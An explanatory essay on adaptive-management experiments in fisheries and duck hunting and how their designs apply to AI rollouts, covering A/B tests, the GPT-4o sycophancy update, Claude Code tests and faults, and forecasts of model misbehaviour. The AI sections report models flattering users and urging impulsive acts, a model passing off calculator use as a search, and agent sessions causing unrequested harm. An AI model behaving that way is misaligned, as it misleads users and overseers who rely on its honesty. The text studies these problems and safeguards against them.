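The results in three areas were not as expected. Managers had closed Area 3 to trawling in 1998, but fish there had not increased significantly. Fish had increased in Area 1, where trawling was still relatively heavy. In the Barrow area, in the west, nearly every group of fish had declined, although most of the area lies in a marine park closed since 1993.

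Keesing and colleagues have no explanation for Barrow, but they suggest that Area 3 never had much seabed life to recover, while Area 1 has patches of hard bottom where sponges do well. This explanation fits the habitat model, because the fish and the seabed animals changed together in Areas 1 and 3. But the researchers offered it after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that a 2010 survey with baited underwater cameras found more of some target species in Area 3 than elsewhere.

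They also suggest that the Area 3 closure may have been in a place of relatively little value to the fishery. This is a common problem with experiments that have to fit around a business, because the areas that are easiest to close are often those where a closure may achieve the least. A company that tries a strict new safeguard only on the users who bring in the least money could likewise learn little about its other users.

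### Reopening protected reefs

On the other side of the continent, Walters and Sainsbury (1990) proposed a properly replicated experiment on the Great Barrier Reef in *Design of a large scale experiment for measuring effects of fishing*. It would include at least eight clusters of reefs and last ten years or more. It would cost between $710,000 and $2.1 million a year, depending on how varied and reliable the fieldwork needed to be. Using several clusters would let researchers compare nearby reefs and then check whether the same difference appeared in other regions.

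Fishing rules on the Great Barrier Reef had already created something like an experiment, because hook-and-line fishing was legal on some reefs while others had been closed for more than a decade. Mapstone, Davies and colleagues (2004), in *The Effects of Line Fishing on the Great Barrier Reef*, found that the two main target species, common coral trout and red throat emperor, were more abundant, larger and older on the closed reefs. Some of these differences were several-fold in the south, but there was almost no difference around Lizard Island, in the north.

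None of this proved that the closures worked, because nobody had comparable data from before the reefs were closed. The closed reefs might always have had more fish. The result from Lizard Island could mean either that poachers were fishing the closed reefs there or that so few people fished the open ones that closing a reef made no difference.

To test whether fishing was responsible, the researchers arranged for fishing on reefs that had been closed. The target species fell to about the same level as on nearby open reefs. If the closed reefs had simply been better habitat, they should have kept more fish than the open ones. Mapstone and colleagues call this the most convincing evidence that the closures had protected fish, but they could get it only by temporarily removing that protection. The equivalent test of an AI safeguard is to switch it off for some users, which is much harder to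 justify because people could be harmed.

The experiment gave a clear answer about the fish that anglers catch but left other questions open. Mapstone and colleagues favour light fishing over poaching as the explanation for the small differences at Lizard Island, because the regions with small differences were also the regions with little fishing, but they describe their arguments as circumstantial. They also checked whether the smaller fish that coral trout eat multiplied where anglers removed the trout. In some situations they seemed to, but the pattern varied with the region, the year and the species, and the researchers did not find it convincing.

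The team then used a computer model to compare policies that could not be tested on the whole reef. It simulated coral trout on nearly 4,000 reefs, with larvae drifting between reefs. Fishers, conservationists, managers and researchers agreed on goals for the fishery and asked for a comparison of three levels of fishing with three levels of closure. Reducing fishing improved catches the most, while adding closures gave the breeding stock the most protection. Fishing had already grown by about half since 1996, and the simulations suggested that this growth would hurt catches considerably more than the new closures would. Mapstone and colleagues left the choice of how much fishing to give up for how much protection to negotiation, because the model could not determine it.

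### Why so few are finished

Experiments like these are uncommon. In *Challenges in Adaptive Management of Riparian and Coastal Ecosystems* (1997), Walters wrote that he had taken part in 25 exercises to plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts. Seven had led to large experiments, and he thought only two of those were well designed. Most of the other 18 exercises had vanished or got stuck in endless refinement of computer models.

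The wider literature is no more encouraging. *Adaptive Management of Biological Systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) found 1,336 articles on adaptive management, of which 61 claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, only 13 of which had published monitoring data to support them. The true number may be higher, since some agencies no doubt learn from their decisions without publishing, but outsiders cannot check what they learned.

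Walters partly blamed the models, which often lacked data on the processes that mattered most. He also blamed the perception that experiments were too expensive, or too dangerous for rare species. He harshly criticized some researchers and officials for seeing experiments as a threat to their existing programmes. He also pointed to real conflicts over values, for instance when an endangered species had done well under the old management and might suffer if the ecosystem around it were restored.

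Even a completed experiment may find only small, inconsistent effects. *Bayesian inference reveals positive but subtle effects of experimental fishery closures* (2018) describes an eight-year experiment in which South Africa alternately opened and closed the waters around two pairs of endangered African penguins' colonies to fishing. After adjusting for changes in prey supply, the researchers found that closures improved chick survival and condition, though not at every site or in every year. At one colony, the estimated gain in population growth exceeded 1% a year, the threshold South African fisheries managers use for a biologically meaningful effect. The researchers recommended keeping the closures, but warned that such experiments will often need more time and space than decision makers want to give them.

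Sainsbury also says the North West Shelf was unusually well suited to experiments. The existing fishery was worth little compared with its possible high-value replacement, and the trawlers could fish elsewhere. The fish were fairly short-lived, so they would respond quickly, and managers had close control over who fished where. Hardly anyone was studying the ecosystem, so managers could not realistically wait for ordinary research to provide the answer.

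AI companies have some of these advantages. They control access closely, and some effects of a change appear within days. But they would often be experimenting on the product that funds the rest of the company, so giving one group a worse version can cost a lot of money.

### What the defenders say

One complaint about these experiments is that their results depend on the choice of models and their starting weights. Sainsbury concedes that two scientists with different backgrounds could choose different models and reach different conclusions. He replies that every fishery assessment involves such choices, and that the usual practice of picking one "best" model only hides them. He published eight versions with equal weights, so anyone who disagreed could change a number and see whether the decision changed too.

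Sainsbury and colleagues partly answer the complaint about cost by recommending that the whole process be simulated before any work at sea, including the surveys and their errors, the final decision, and how well people carry it out. Managers can then reject plans that fail even in a simplified model of the ocean. Sainsbury and colleagues admit that a plan can still fail under a model nobody tried, and that no adequate objective method exists for choosing or weighting the models.

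How scarce finished projects are depends largely on what counts as one. The best-known success, on the North West Shelf, would hardly qualify under a strict definition, because managers never formally adopted the method, changed the rules partway through and acted partly for other reasons. Yet Sainsbury thought the analysis had strongly influenced the rules, and he and the managers still had a way of thinking about what to do when the Australian trawlers arrived.

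Sainsbury also thought that people were overlooking less drastic opportunities to experiment. Few fisheries could justify closing a large area of sea. But managers change smaller rules all the time, and hardly ever consider how to introduce a change so that they learn whether it works. For example, many had required nets with larger holes so that young fish could escape, although studies in the late 1980s found that many of the escaping fish died anyway. Sainsbury suggested that managers might introduce a new mesh size in a way that kept up the fleet's income and also tested whether the rule helped. They could do this by starting in some areas before others.

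## How forecasts are used to compare rival models of duck populations

Managers can compare forecasts from rival explanations even when the same rules apply to everyone. The US Fish and Wildlife Service began doing this in 1995 to set mallard hunting rules. Mallards make up a large share of the ducks American hunters shoot.

### A dispute about hunting deaths

In the 1960s and early 1970s, some people wanted strict limits on duck hunting and others wanted very loose ones, and nobody knew how much hunting reduced the population. *Accumulating evidence in ecology* (Nichols, Kendall and Boomer, 2019) describes the attempts to find out. Researchers developed new statistical methods, applied them to large existing datasets and got mixed results. Others repeated the analyses with more data and then pooled the studies, but the answer was still unclear. Meanwhile, the Service had to announce new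 rules every year.

Its 1995 programme, called adaptive harvest management, turned the dispute into four models of the mallards that breed in the middle of the continent. Each model takes a position on two disagreements among biologists. The first is whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths, so that every duck shot in the autumn means one fewer in the spring, or replace them, because many of those ducks would have died anyway. The second is how much it matters that some hens do not breed when there are too many ducks for the available ponds.

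| | Crowding reduces breeding a little | Crowding reduces breeding a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunting deaths add to natural deaths** | Hunting does the most damage | Hunting reduces numbers, but the survivors breed better |
| **Hunting deaths replace natural deaths** | Hunting reduces numbers less, but breeding makes up little of the loss | Hunting does the least damage |

Jim Nichols, a government scientist who worked on the programme, said in Ducks Unlimited's podcast episode *Waterfowl Harvest Management Series, Part 11* that the four models were meant to be extremes, with the truth probably somewhere between them. Each started with a weight of 25%. The Service could have used decades of data to calculate better starting weights, but then supporters of the models with lower weights could have complained that the comparison was rigged.

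### One year of the contest

Each May, crews count mallards and ponds from the air. Ponds matter because wet years produce many more ducklings. A researcher spent three years looking for farming statistics that would improve the forecasts and found none worth adding.

The Service then chooses among a closed season and three sets of rules. In the Mississippi Flyway, one of the four regions it uses to manage migrating ducks, the restrictive rules allow 30 days of hunting and two mallards a day. The moderate rules allow 45 days and the liberal rules allow 60, and both allow four mallards a day. For each set of rules, a computer estimates the long-term harvest under all four models and averages the estimates using the models' weights. The Service says it aims to make that harvest as large as possible, which requires keeping the population healthy.

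Once the Service has set the rules, each model forecasts the number of mallards in the following spring. The next survey shows how far off each forecast was. The Service then uses Bayes' theorem to update each model's weight based on its error, and the new weights help determine the next rules.

The rules depend heavily on the number of ducks. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) sets out the strategy for the 2025 season. With 5 million ponds and liberal rules the year before, the season would be closed at 4 million mallards, restrictive at 4.5 million, moderate at 5 million and liberal from 5.25 million upwards. The 2024 survey found 6.61 million mallards, so the strategy called for liberal rules. The Service now makes this choice in the autumn of the year before the season, so the survey is well over a year old when hunting starts.

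### How the weights moved

The dispute about breeding was easier to settle than the one about hunting. By 2005, the two models in which crowding has little effect on breeding together had 91% of the weight, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *AHM Report 2005* (2005). The evidence on hunting was still "equivocal", with 58% of the weight on the models in which hunting deaths add to natural ones.

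By 2019 the model combining added deaths with a weak effect of crowding had a probability of about 72%. The model combining replaced deaths with a weak effect of crowding had 28%, and the other two were near zero. The two leading models had started with equal probabilities, so the evidence from 24 years of surveys was only about 2.6 times as probable under the first as under the second. A single good experiment could easily provide stronger evidence.

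Nichols and colleagues give two reasons for the slow progress. The Service chose rules to produce a good harvest, and any learning was a by-product. It also scored the models only on the total number of ducks, although they differed on survival and breeding. A model's total can be right because two errors cancel out. The Service already had other data that would have helped, including hunters' reports of leg bands and the ratio of young ducks to adults among those shot.

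A report by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2002) corrected an 11% upward bias in the models' estimates of how fast the population grew. The Service applied the corrections back to 1995, so the early part of the record no longer consisted purely of forecasts made in advance.

In 2022 the Service replaced the four weighted models with a single model that also uses data on bands and young ducks. The new model estimates how far hunting deaths add to natural ones, instead of choosing between added and replaced deaths, and updates that estimate each year. The estimate can fall between the two extremes, where Nichols guessed the truth lay.

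### A forecast with no biology in it

Shortly before the change, Koons, Riecke and colleagues (2022) asked in *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* whether the leading model was any good. Their co-author Scott Boomer coordinates the working group behind the programme and also co-wrote the 2019 paper with Nichols.

They compared the four models with a null model, a simple forecast that leaves out the proposed mechanism. Their null model predicted that next year's population would be the same as this year's. Weather forecasters use a similar test, since a sophisticated forecast is of little use if it is no more accurate than guessing that tomorrow will be like today.

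From 1996 to 2019, the null model had the same typical error as the leading duck model but less than a sixth of its bias, which is the average error after overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The duck models tended to forecast too few mallards, while the null model's errors in each direction roughly balanced. A second null model, which also used the number of wetlands, had even less bias.

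The comparison of bias is a little unfair, because the null model's yearly errors always add up to the total change in the population. The Service counted 8.8 million mallards in 1995 and 9.7 million in 2019. Spread over 24 years, that increase gives the null model a bias of less than 40,000 ducks a year, or about 0.4% of the average population. An increase six times as large would still give a bias under 3%.

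The tie on typical error is harder to dismiss. The null model's forecasts differed from the Service's counts by about 8% in an average year, which left plenty of room for a better model. The leading model included hunting, survival, breeding and ponds, but its forecasts were typically no closer.

This does not prove that the leading model had the wrong mechanism. Koons and colleagues explain that a model can fail such a test because its mechanism is unimportant or badly described, because there are too few data, or because something else is hiding the effect. Managers also cannot replace the duck models with the null model, since it makes the same forecast whether they close the season or allow 60 days of hunting. The null model is useful as a warning that a high weight may not mean much.

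### How a wrong model gains weight

Suppose two models forecast 9 million and 8 million ducks, each with a standard deviation of 1 million, and the survey finds 10 million. That count is about 4.5 times as probable under the first model, so the first model's weight rises from 50% to 82%. If the forecasts and the count are the same the next year, its weight rises to 95%, even though both models forecast too few ducks in both years and repeating the first year's count would have predicted the second year's exactly.

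A simulation study suggests that managers cannot rely on model weights to reveal a poor set of models. Nichols and colleagues expect the weights in such a set to rise and fall instead of settling on one model. The study, *Evaluating mallard adaptive management models with time series* (Conn and Kendall, 2004), applied the programme's method to simulated duck populations whose true dynamics were known. In some cases the true model was among those being compared, and in others it was not.

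In some simulated situations, the method favoured the model with added deaths and a weak effect of crowding, even though a different model had generated the data. The same model led the real comparison in 2019. Its lead could still be justified, but the simulation shows that the method can produce such a lead by mistake.

Conn and Kendall recommended including models with different mathematical forms and making every model's forecasts reflect all the uncertainty in its estimates. They also wanted the models to represent uncertainty in similar ways, since a model that forecasts a wide range loses less weight when its forecast is far off. When they added uncertainty, the weights moved more steadily but took longer to reach the right answer. A company in a hurry would not welcome that delay, but confidence that comes sooner because the forecasts ignored some of the uncertainty is not very reliable.

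### Rules that follow the ducks

Even with better forecasts, the effects of hunting would have been hard to separate from those of crowding, because the programme is designed to allow more hunting when ducks are plentiful. Crowding might itself make ducks more likely to die of natural causes, for example by leaving them less food. Survival would then fall in the years with the most hunting, even if hunting deaths merely replaced natural ones.

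None of the four models allowed crowding to affect natural survival. Koons and colleagues point out that the share of mallards shot is closely correlated with changes in population density, so the models may have attributed deaths caused by crowding to hunting. The apparent evidence that hunting deaths add to natural deaths could result from this omission.

The Service also did not try very different rules. It has used liberal rules for these mallards every year since 1998. According to its 2024 report, it has no experience so far with the restrictive or moderate rules in their current form, so it has to estimate their effects partly from earlier assumptions. This could also help explain the tie with the null model, because even a perfect account of hunting has little chance to improve a forecast if the hunting rules hardly vary.

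When the Service did make a change, it applied it everywhere. From 2002 it let seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later. An analysis had suggested this would increase the share of mallards shot by about 15%. The latest estimate is about 4%, but it is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. The Service strongly cautions that a reliable estimate would require controls and random assignment.

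### What the defenders say

Nichols admits that the programme has not settled how hunting affects mallards, but he argues that its decisions have improved. He also argues that testing forecasts against new data 25 times is a better way to learn than analysing the same 25 years of data once. Koons and colleagues credit the programme with bringing opposing groups into a structured process and getting people used to considering more than one model.

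It is hard to check whether the decisions improved, because no comparable population was managed under the old system at the same time. But managers can certainly make good decisions without knowing the mechanism. Under the 2025 strategy, the rules are liberal whenever there are at least 6 million mallards, regardless of the number of ponds, provided the previous year's rules were liberal. The population stayed above that level in every survey from 1992 to 2024. If the same threshold had applied throughout, settling the argument about hunting deaths would not have changed the rules in any of those years, so the answer would have had little value for setting them.

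That defence weakens as duck numbers fall. HuntingLife reported that the 2026 survey found 5.9 million mallards, 11% fewer than in 2025. Ducks Unlimited's chief scientist said this was the lowest level in over 30 years. The survey's headline count does not cover exactly the same area as the count used to set the rules. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* still forecast liberal rules for 2027–28, and its experts blamed drought and lost habitat, not hunting. But if numbers keep falling, the Service will have to decide how much a stricter season would help without having tried one in more than 25 years.

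### What an AI company could copy

The programme's method of record-keeping would be easy to adapt to AI rollouts. The company with the chat assistant could record each hypothesis's forecast, with a margin of error, before each stage of a rollout. After the stage, it could publish the updated weight it gives each hypothesis, so that outsiders could see whether its views had changed. If it later revised a hypothesis, it should keep the original forecasts and their scores.

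The company should also include a null model, such as a forecast that next month's rate of harmful advice will equal this month's. If none of the hypotheses beats that forecast, the company should look for new ones before relying on the most accurate one. It should also measure the intermediate steps each hypothesis proposes, as well as the total rate of harmful advice. For the memory hypothesis, it could check whether harmful answers tend to follow a stored note about a user's doubts.

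A company could make and score a forecast every week, a large advantage over the Service, which gets one survey a year. But more forecasts would not solve the problem the Service faces because it sets hunting rules in response to duck numbers. Suppose the company tightens its safeguards whenever reports of harm jump. Some jumps will be due to chance or a passing news story, and reports will then fall whatever the company does. After a year of weekly forecasts, the safeguards could look very effective even if they had prevented nothing.

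Randomly assigning users to arms breaks this link, because chance determines which users get the tighter safeguard within the same week. The null model then becomes the forecast that every arm will have the same rate of harm, and a hypothesis has to predict the differences between arms better than that forecast does.

With arms, the company could also choose its next test based on what it still does not know. Nichols and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary species living at 40 of 50 sites. Researchers are unsure how often it disappears from a site and how often it moves into an empty one, and they can either leave the sites alone or remove the species from 20 of them. Removing it tends to teach them more when they are already fairly sure how often it disappears, because they can only see it move into empty sites. Similarly, once the chat company had nearly ruled out its users as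 the cause, it could stop recruiting different kinds of users and put more people into the arms that separate the effects of the new training from those of the memory feature.

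## A/B tests at AI labs

AI labs regularly assign users at random to different versions of a product, so they could already run a trial like this. But the live tests that outsiders know about have mostly measured whether people liked a version or kept using it. The best documented is OpenAI's test of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

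### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company built and checked the update. OpenAI often tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them in one new version. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

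The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions and ran safety checks, which mostly concerned malicious users. In-house experts also talked to it, which the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up rates, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the product.

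The fixed tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes a New York Times passage in which four employees said that users were also more likely to come back to it daily. But some of the experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them too readily, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company chose to rely on the good results despite the experts' unease.

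The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

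OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In its longer account, it promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give its expert testers more say, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

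### What the A/B test could have ruled out

OpenAI's test could have rejected the hypothesis that users would like the update, but it could not show whether they liked it for being more helpful or more flattering, because either would increase approval and use.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. If users were as likely to prefer a version that was only more flattering as one that was more helpful, the ratio was 1 and the result was not evidence for either explanation.

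The experts' unease was much less precise, but it could still have been better evidence. If they would feel that something was off with 60% of flattering models and 20% of helpful ones, their unease would be three times as likely with a flattering model, which is enough to raise the probability of flattery from 50% to 75%.

To detect sycophancy in the A/B test, OpenAI would have had to grade a sample of answers from both versions. Even then, the test would have measured only the difference between them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who had had incredible conversations with ChatGPT. If the old version was already too agreeable, comparing the new one with it would have made the new one look less sycophantic than it was.

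The test also could not show which change caused the sycophancy. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up data probably made this worse. OpenAI had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so testing them one at a time might not have revealed the problem.

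Three changes, each either included or left out, make eight possible versions. Five could have been enough for OpenAI: the old model, the full update, and three versions that each left out one change. If sycophancy fell only without the thumbs-up signal, that signal would be the likely cause. But if any two of the changes were enough to cause the problem, leaving out one would make no difference, and OpenAI would need all eight versions. It could have compared the versions on fixed questions before any user saw them.

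### Shorter plans and a hidden price

Approval is also hard to interpret when people are supposed to supervise the product. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programmer, has a "plan mode" in which it outlines its approach and waits for the user to agree before writing code. In March 2026 a developer discovered that Anthropic was testing different kinds of plan on paying users.

According to *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users*, the test had four variants, called "null", "trim", "cut" and "cap", which removed progressively more from the plan. The strictest, "cap", limited plans to 40 lines and banned background sections and prose paragraphs. Anthropic recorded each user's variant, the length of each plan, and whether the user approved it. The article criticizes Anthropic for giving users no notice and no way to opt out, and because teammates could get noticeably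 different plans without knowing why.

These records could have shown that people approve short plans less often. If people approved them more often, the reason would be unclear, because the short plans might have been easier to understand or the test might have removed the paragraph containing the mistake.

Figures that Anthropic published later make the second possibility worrying. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of its plans. People evidently read the plans, so a change that makes them reject fewer could weaken one of the few checks they take seriously. Anthropic could investigate by recording how often users later undo the work, or by putting known mistakes into plans in a practice environment and seeing who notices them.

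A month later, another Anthropic test affected people who were not supposed to be in it. Claude Code had been part of the $20-a-month plan, but on 22 April the company's public pricing page listed it only on plans costing $100 or more. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, said the company was running a test on about 2% of new sign-ups. He later said that changing the public page had been a mistake, and Anthropic reversed the change within hours.

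This is an example of interference between arms, in which treating one group changes outcomes for another group or for people outside the test. For those few hours, the comparison group could also see the new terms, and some of them may have decided not to sign up. Simon Willison, a programmer and existing customer who taught others to use Claude Code, wrote in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (2026) that OpenAI's rival product now looked like a safer choice for his teaching materials. If he had switched, Anthropic's data on new sign-ups would not have shown the loss.

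### Three faults in one product

While Anthropic was running these tests, it was also investigating why users thought Claude Code had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that several felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the trouble to three product changes.

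| Change | In effect (2026) | Who could notice | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Users who returned to a session after more than an hour | A bug kept deleting it, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
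| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | Users of three models | Code quality fell |

Only the first two overlapped, for about two weeks. But each affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation. Neither its staff nor its standard tests reproduced the problems.

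A fault that affects few people is easy to miss in an average. Suppose users complain about 2% of sessions, and the deletion bug doubles this rate in the 10% of sessions left idle. The overall rate rises only to 2.2%, an increase that could easily be chance. The team would see the doubling if it looked at idle sessions separately, but it would first need a reason to suspect them.

Overlap also makes it harder to judge a fix. Anthropic restored the old reasoning level on 7 April, three days before it fixed the bug. If it had checked only whether complaints stopped that day, it might have concluded that the changed level had been harmless.

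The third change went out on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so a customer who switched models got new instructions too. To separate the effects of the model and the instructions, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions and reran a wider set of tests. In one test it found a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and the new model could not have caused the drop in Opus 4.6.

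Two unrelated experiments had made the bug even harder to find. One concerned how Anthropic's internal version queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, including when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

A company can separate the effects of overlapping changes by assigning each one independently at random, as in the four-arm trial of the chat assistant. To measure the effect of a bug, it can randomly assign the update that contains the bug. It also has to compare combinations of changes, because if one version of the display suppressed the bug, an average over all users would understate the bug's effect.

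Users outside a lab can sometimes find useful evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses. She found that Claude had shifted from doing research first to editing first. Such an intermediate step could help explain a decline in quality, but she could not randomly assign the suspected changes to find out which one was responsible.

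Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model and to have more of its staff use the public version. Changes that might make Claude less capable will go out gradually, after an extra period of observation. These steps should catch faults earlier, but several gradual rollouts could still obscure one another's effects if Anthropic does not assign users to each one independently.

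### Do A/B tests reward retention?

Some critics think A/B tests cause a deeper problem than missed faults, because a company that keeps only the updates that bring users back is selecting for whatever has that effect. Being helpful brings people back, but so can flattering them, ending every answer with another question, encouraging them to see the chatbot as a friend, or hiding that it does not know something. The company can end up with a chatbot that has these habits without anyone wanting them.

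Suppose each update changes helpfulness and flattery by independent random amounts drawn from the same bell curve centered on zero, and both qualities bring users back equally strongly. If the company releases only updates that raise its return rate, three-quarters of the released updates will increase flattery. If flattery's effect is half as strong as helpfulness's, the share is still about 65%.

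The GPT-4o episode is the main evidence that this happens in practice. The Decoder, summarizing reporting by The New York Times, writes that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The version that won the A/B test had brought users back more often, and a team objected that it was too sycophantic. But this is one update at one company, and OpenAI's account lists usage as only one of several things it measured.

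A/B tests may have little power to shape a model, since a decision to release or reject an update conveys at most one bit of information, while training adjusts the model in response to huge numbers of scored answers. This is less reassuring when users' approval influences both, as it did in the GPT-4o update. Their approval affected the training through the thumbs-up signal, and then helped to decide whether the result was good enough to launch.

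Random assignment does not by itself favour retention, because a company can measure anything it likes in each arm. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that early A/B tests found less sycophancy with GPT-5's main fast model than with the latest version of GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

OpenAI has also been willing to disappoint some loyal users. It scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, although 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people, still used it every day. Some of them protested that its successor was cold. But a company loses little by annoying one user in a thousand, and OpenAI's willingness would be tested more if a safer version made people in general use the product less.

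### Measuring harm in real use

OpenAI's GPT-5 measurement is the clearest public example of an A/B test with a safety outcome. The company had already found that sycophancy fell by about 64% on a fixed set of messages. It used the A/B test to check whether sycophancy also fell in real conversations, and it did.

OpenAI called the result preliminary. The test could not show why sycophancy had fallen, because the two models differed in many ways. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If it used the same kind of score to grade the A/B test, part of the measured improvement could come from GPT-5 learning to get better scores rather than becoming less sycophantic.

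In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. That is a large effect on a serious harm, but because the figure covers the whole update, we can't tell from it which part worked.

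Anthropic has published harm rates for two competing safeguards in Claude Code. With manual approval, the user has to approve each risky action. In auto mode, a classifier checks the actions and blocks those that look dangerous. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

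Anthropic had not randomly assigned people to the two safeguards. Users who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or may have been doing different work. The flagging could also distort the result. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 in each group contained serious harm. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be exactly 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two safeguards were equally safe. Anthropic would need the rates for all sessions to rule this out.

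It had better evidence from a separate experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the hypothesis that repeated requests wear people down. If so, asking less often might make them more careful.

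### Forecasts of misbehaviour

OpenAI has also begun to forecast how often a new model will misbehave and then check whether the forecast was right. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains the method. The company takes recent conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. An AI grader checks the new answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and after the release it checks real conversations too.

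The full study is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 and fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They also registered three hypotheses in advance:

1. The forecasts would beat a null model that expected every rate to stay the same as for the previous model. The evidence did not support this. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66).
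2. The forecasts would beat estimates based on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. They did, though only narrowly by the usual statistical standard (p = 0.047).
3. No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about three in 100,000 responses. An automated audit found none.

As with the mallards, the null model was hard to beat because many rates hardly changed. The simulation was closer than the null model in eight of the 11 cases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. A company most needs to know about these large changes, but it cannot tell in advance which rates will change that much.

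The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2.

They considered two explanations for their errors. The simulation might not have behaved like the real product, or people might have talked to the new model about different things. To test the first, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. To test the second, they changed only the source of the conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without them, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

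The study also supports testing versions at the same time. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI altered its system prompts and made other adjustments during this period, which may have caused some of the variation. Whatever the cause, such variation would distort a before-and-after comparison.

No AI lab appears to have announced a rollout designed to compare rival explanations of a risk, although labs publish few of their live tests and one may have run such a rollout privately. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used similar methods. They wrote down hypotheses, included a null model and separated two possible causes of bad forecasts by changing one at a time. They did not separate possible causes of the misbehaviour itself.

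The company with the chat assistant could use the same method by replaying old conversations with the new training and the memory feature each switched on or off, and counting how often the assistant encouraged someone to stop taking medicine. No user would see the answers. If one hypothesis failed badly, the company might not need to test it on real people.

Replaying conversations would be less useful for slow or rare harms. OpenAI simulates only one answer at a time, so it would miss a user's doubt about a drug growing over several months. It also does not expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including such a failure.

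## What tiered access to AI models can and cannot show

Some AI companies already give different groups of people different safeguards at the same time, much like the arms of a staged rollout. Because the companies choose who gets which safeguards, the groups were different to begin with, and comparing them provides only observational evidence.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 shows how little a company can learn without a comparison group. When OpenAI released the largest of the four sizes in November 2019, it wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, the people who might misuse it may not have tried yet, or they may have misused it without anyone noticing. OpenAI made each size available to everyone, so it had no group without the new model that might have helped it choose between these explanations.

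### One model, three sets of safeguards

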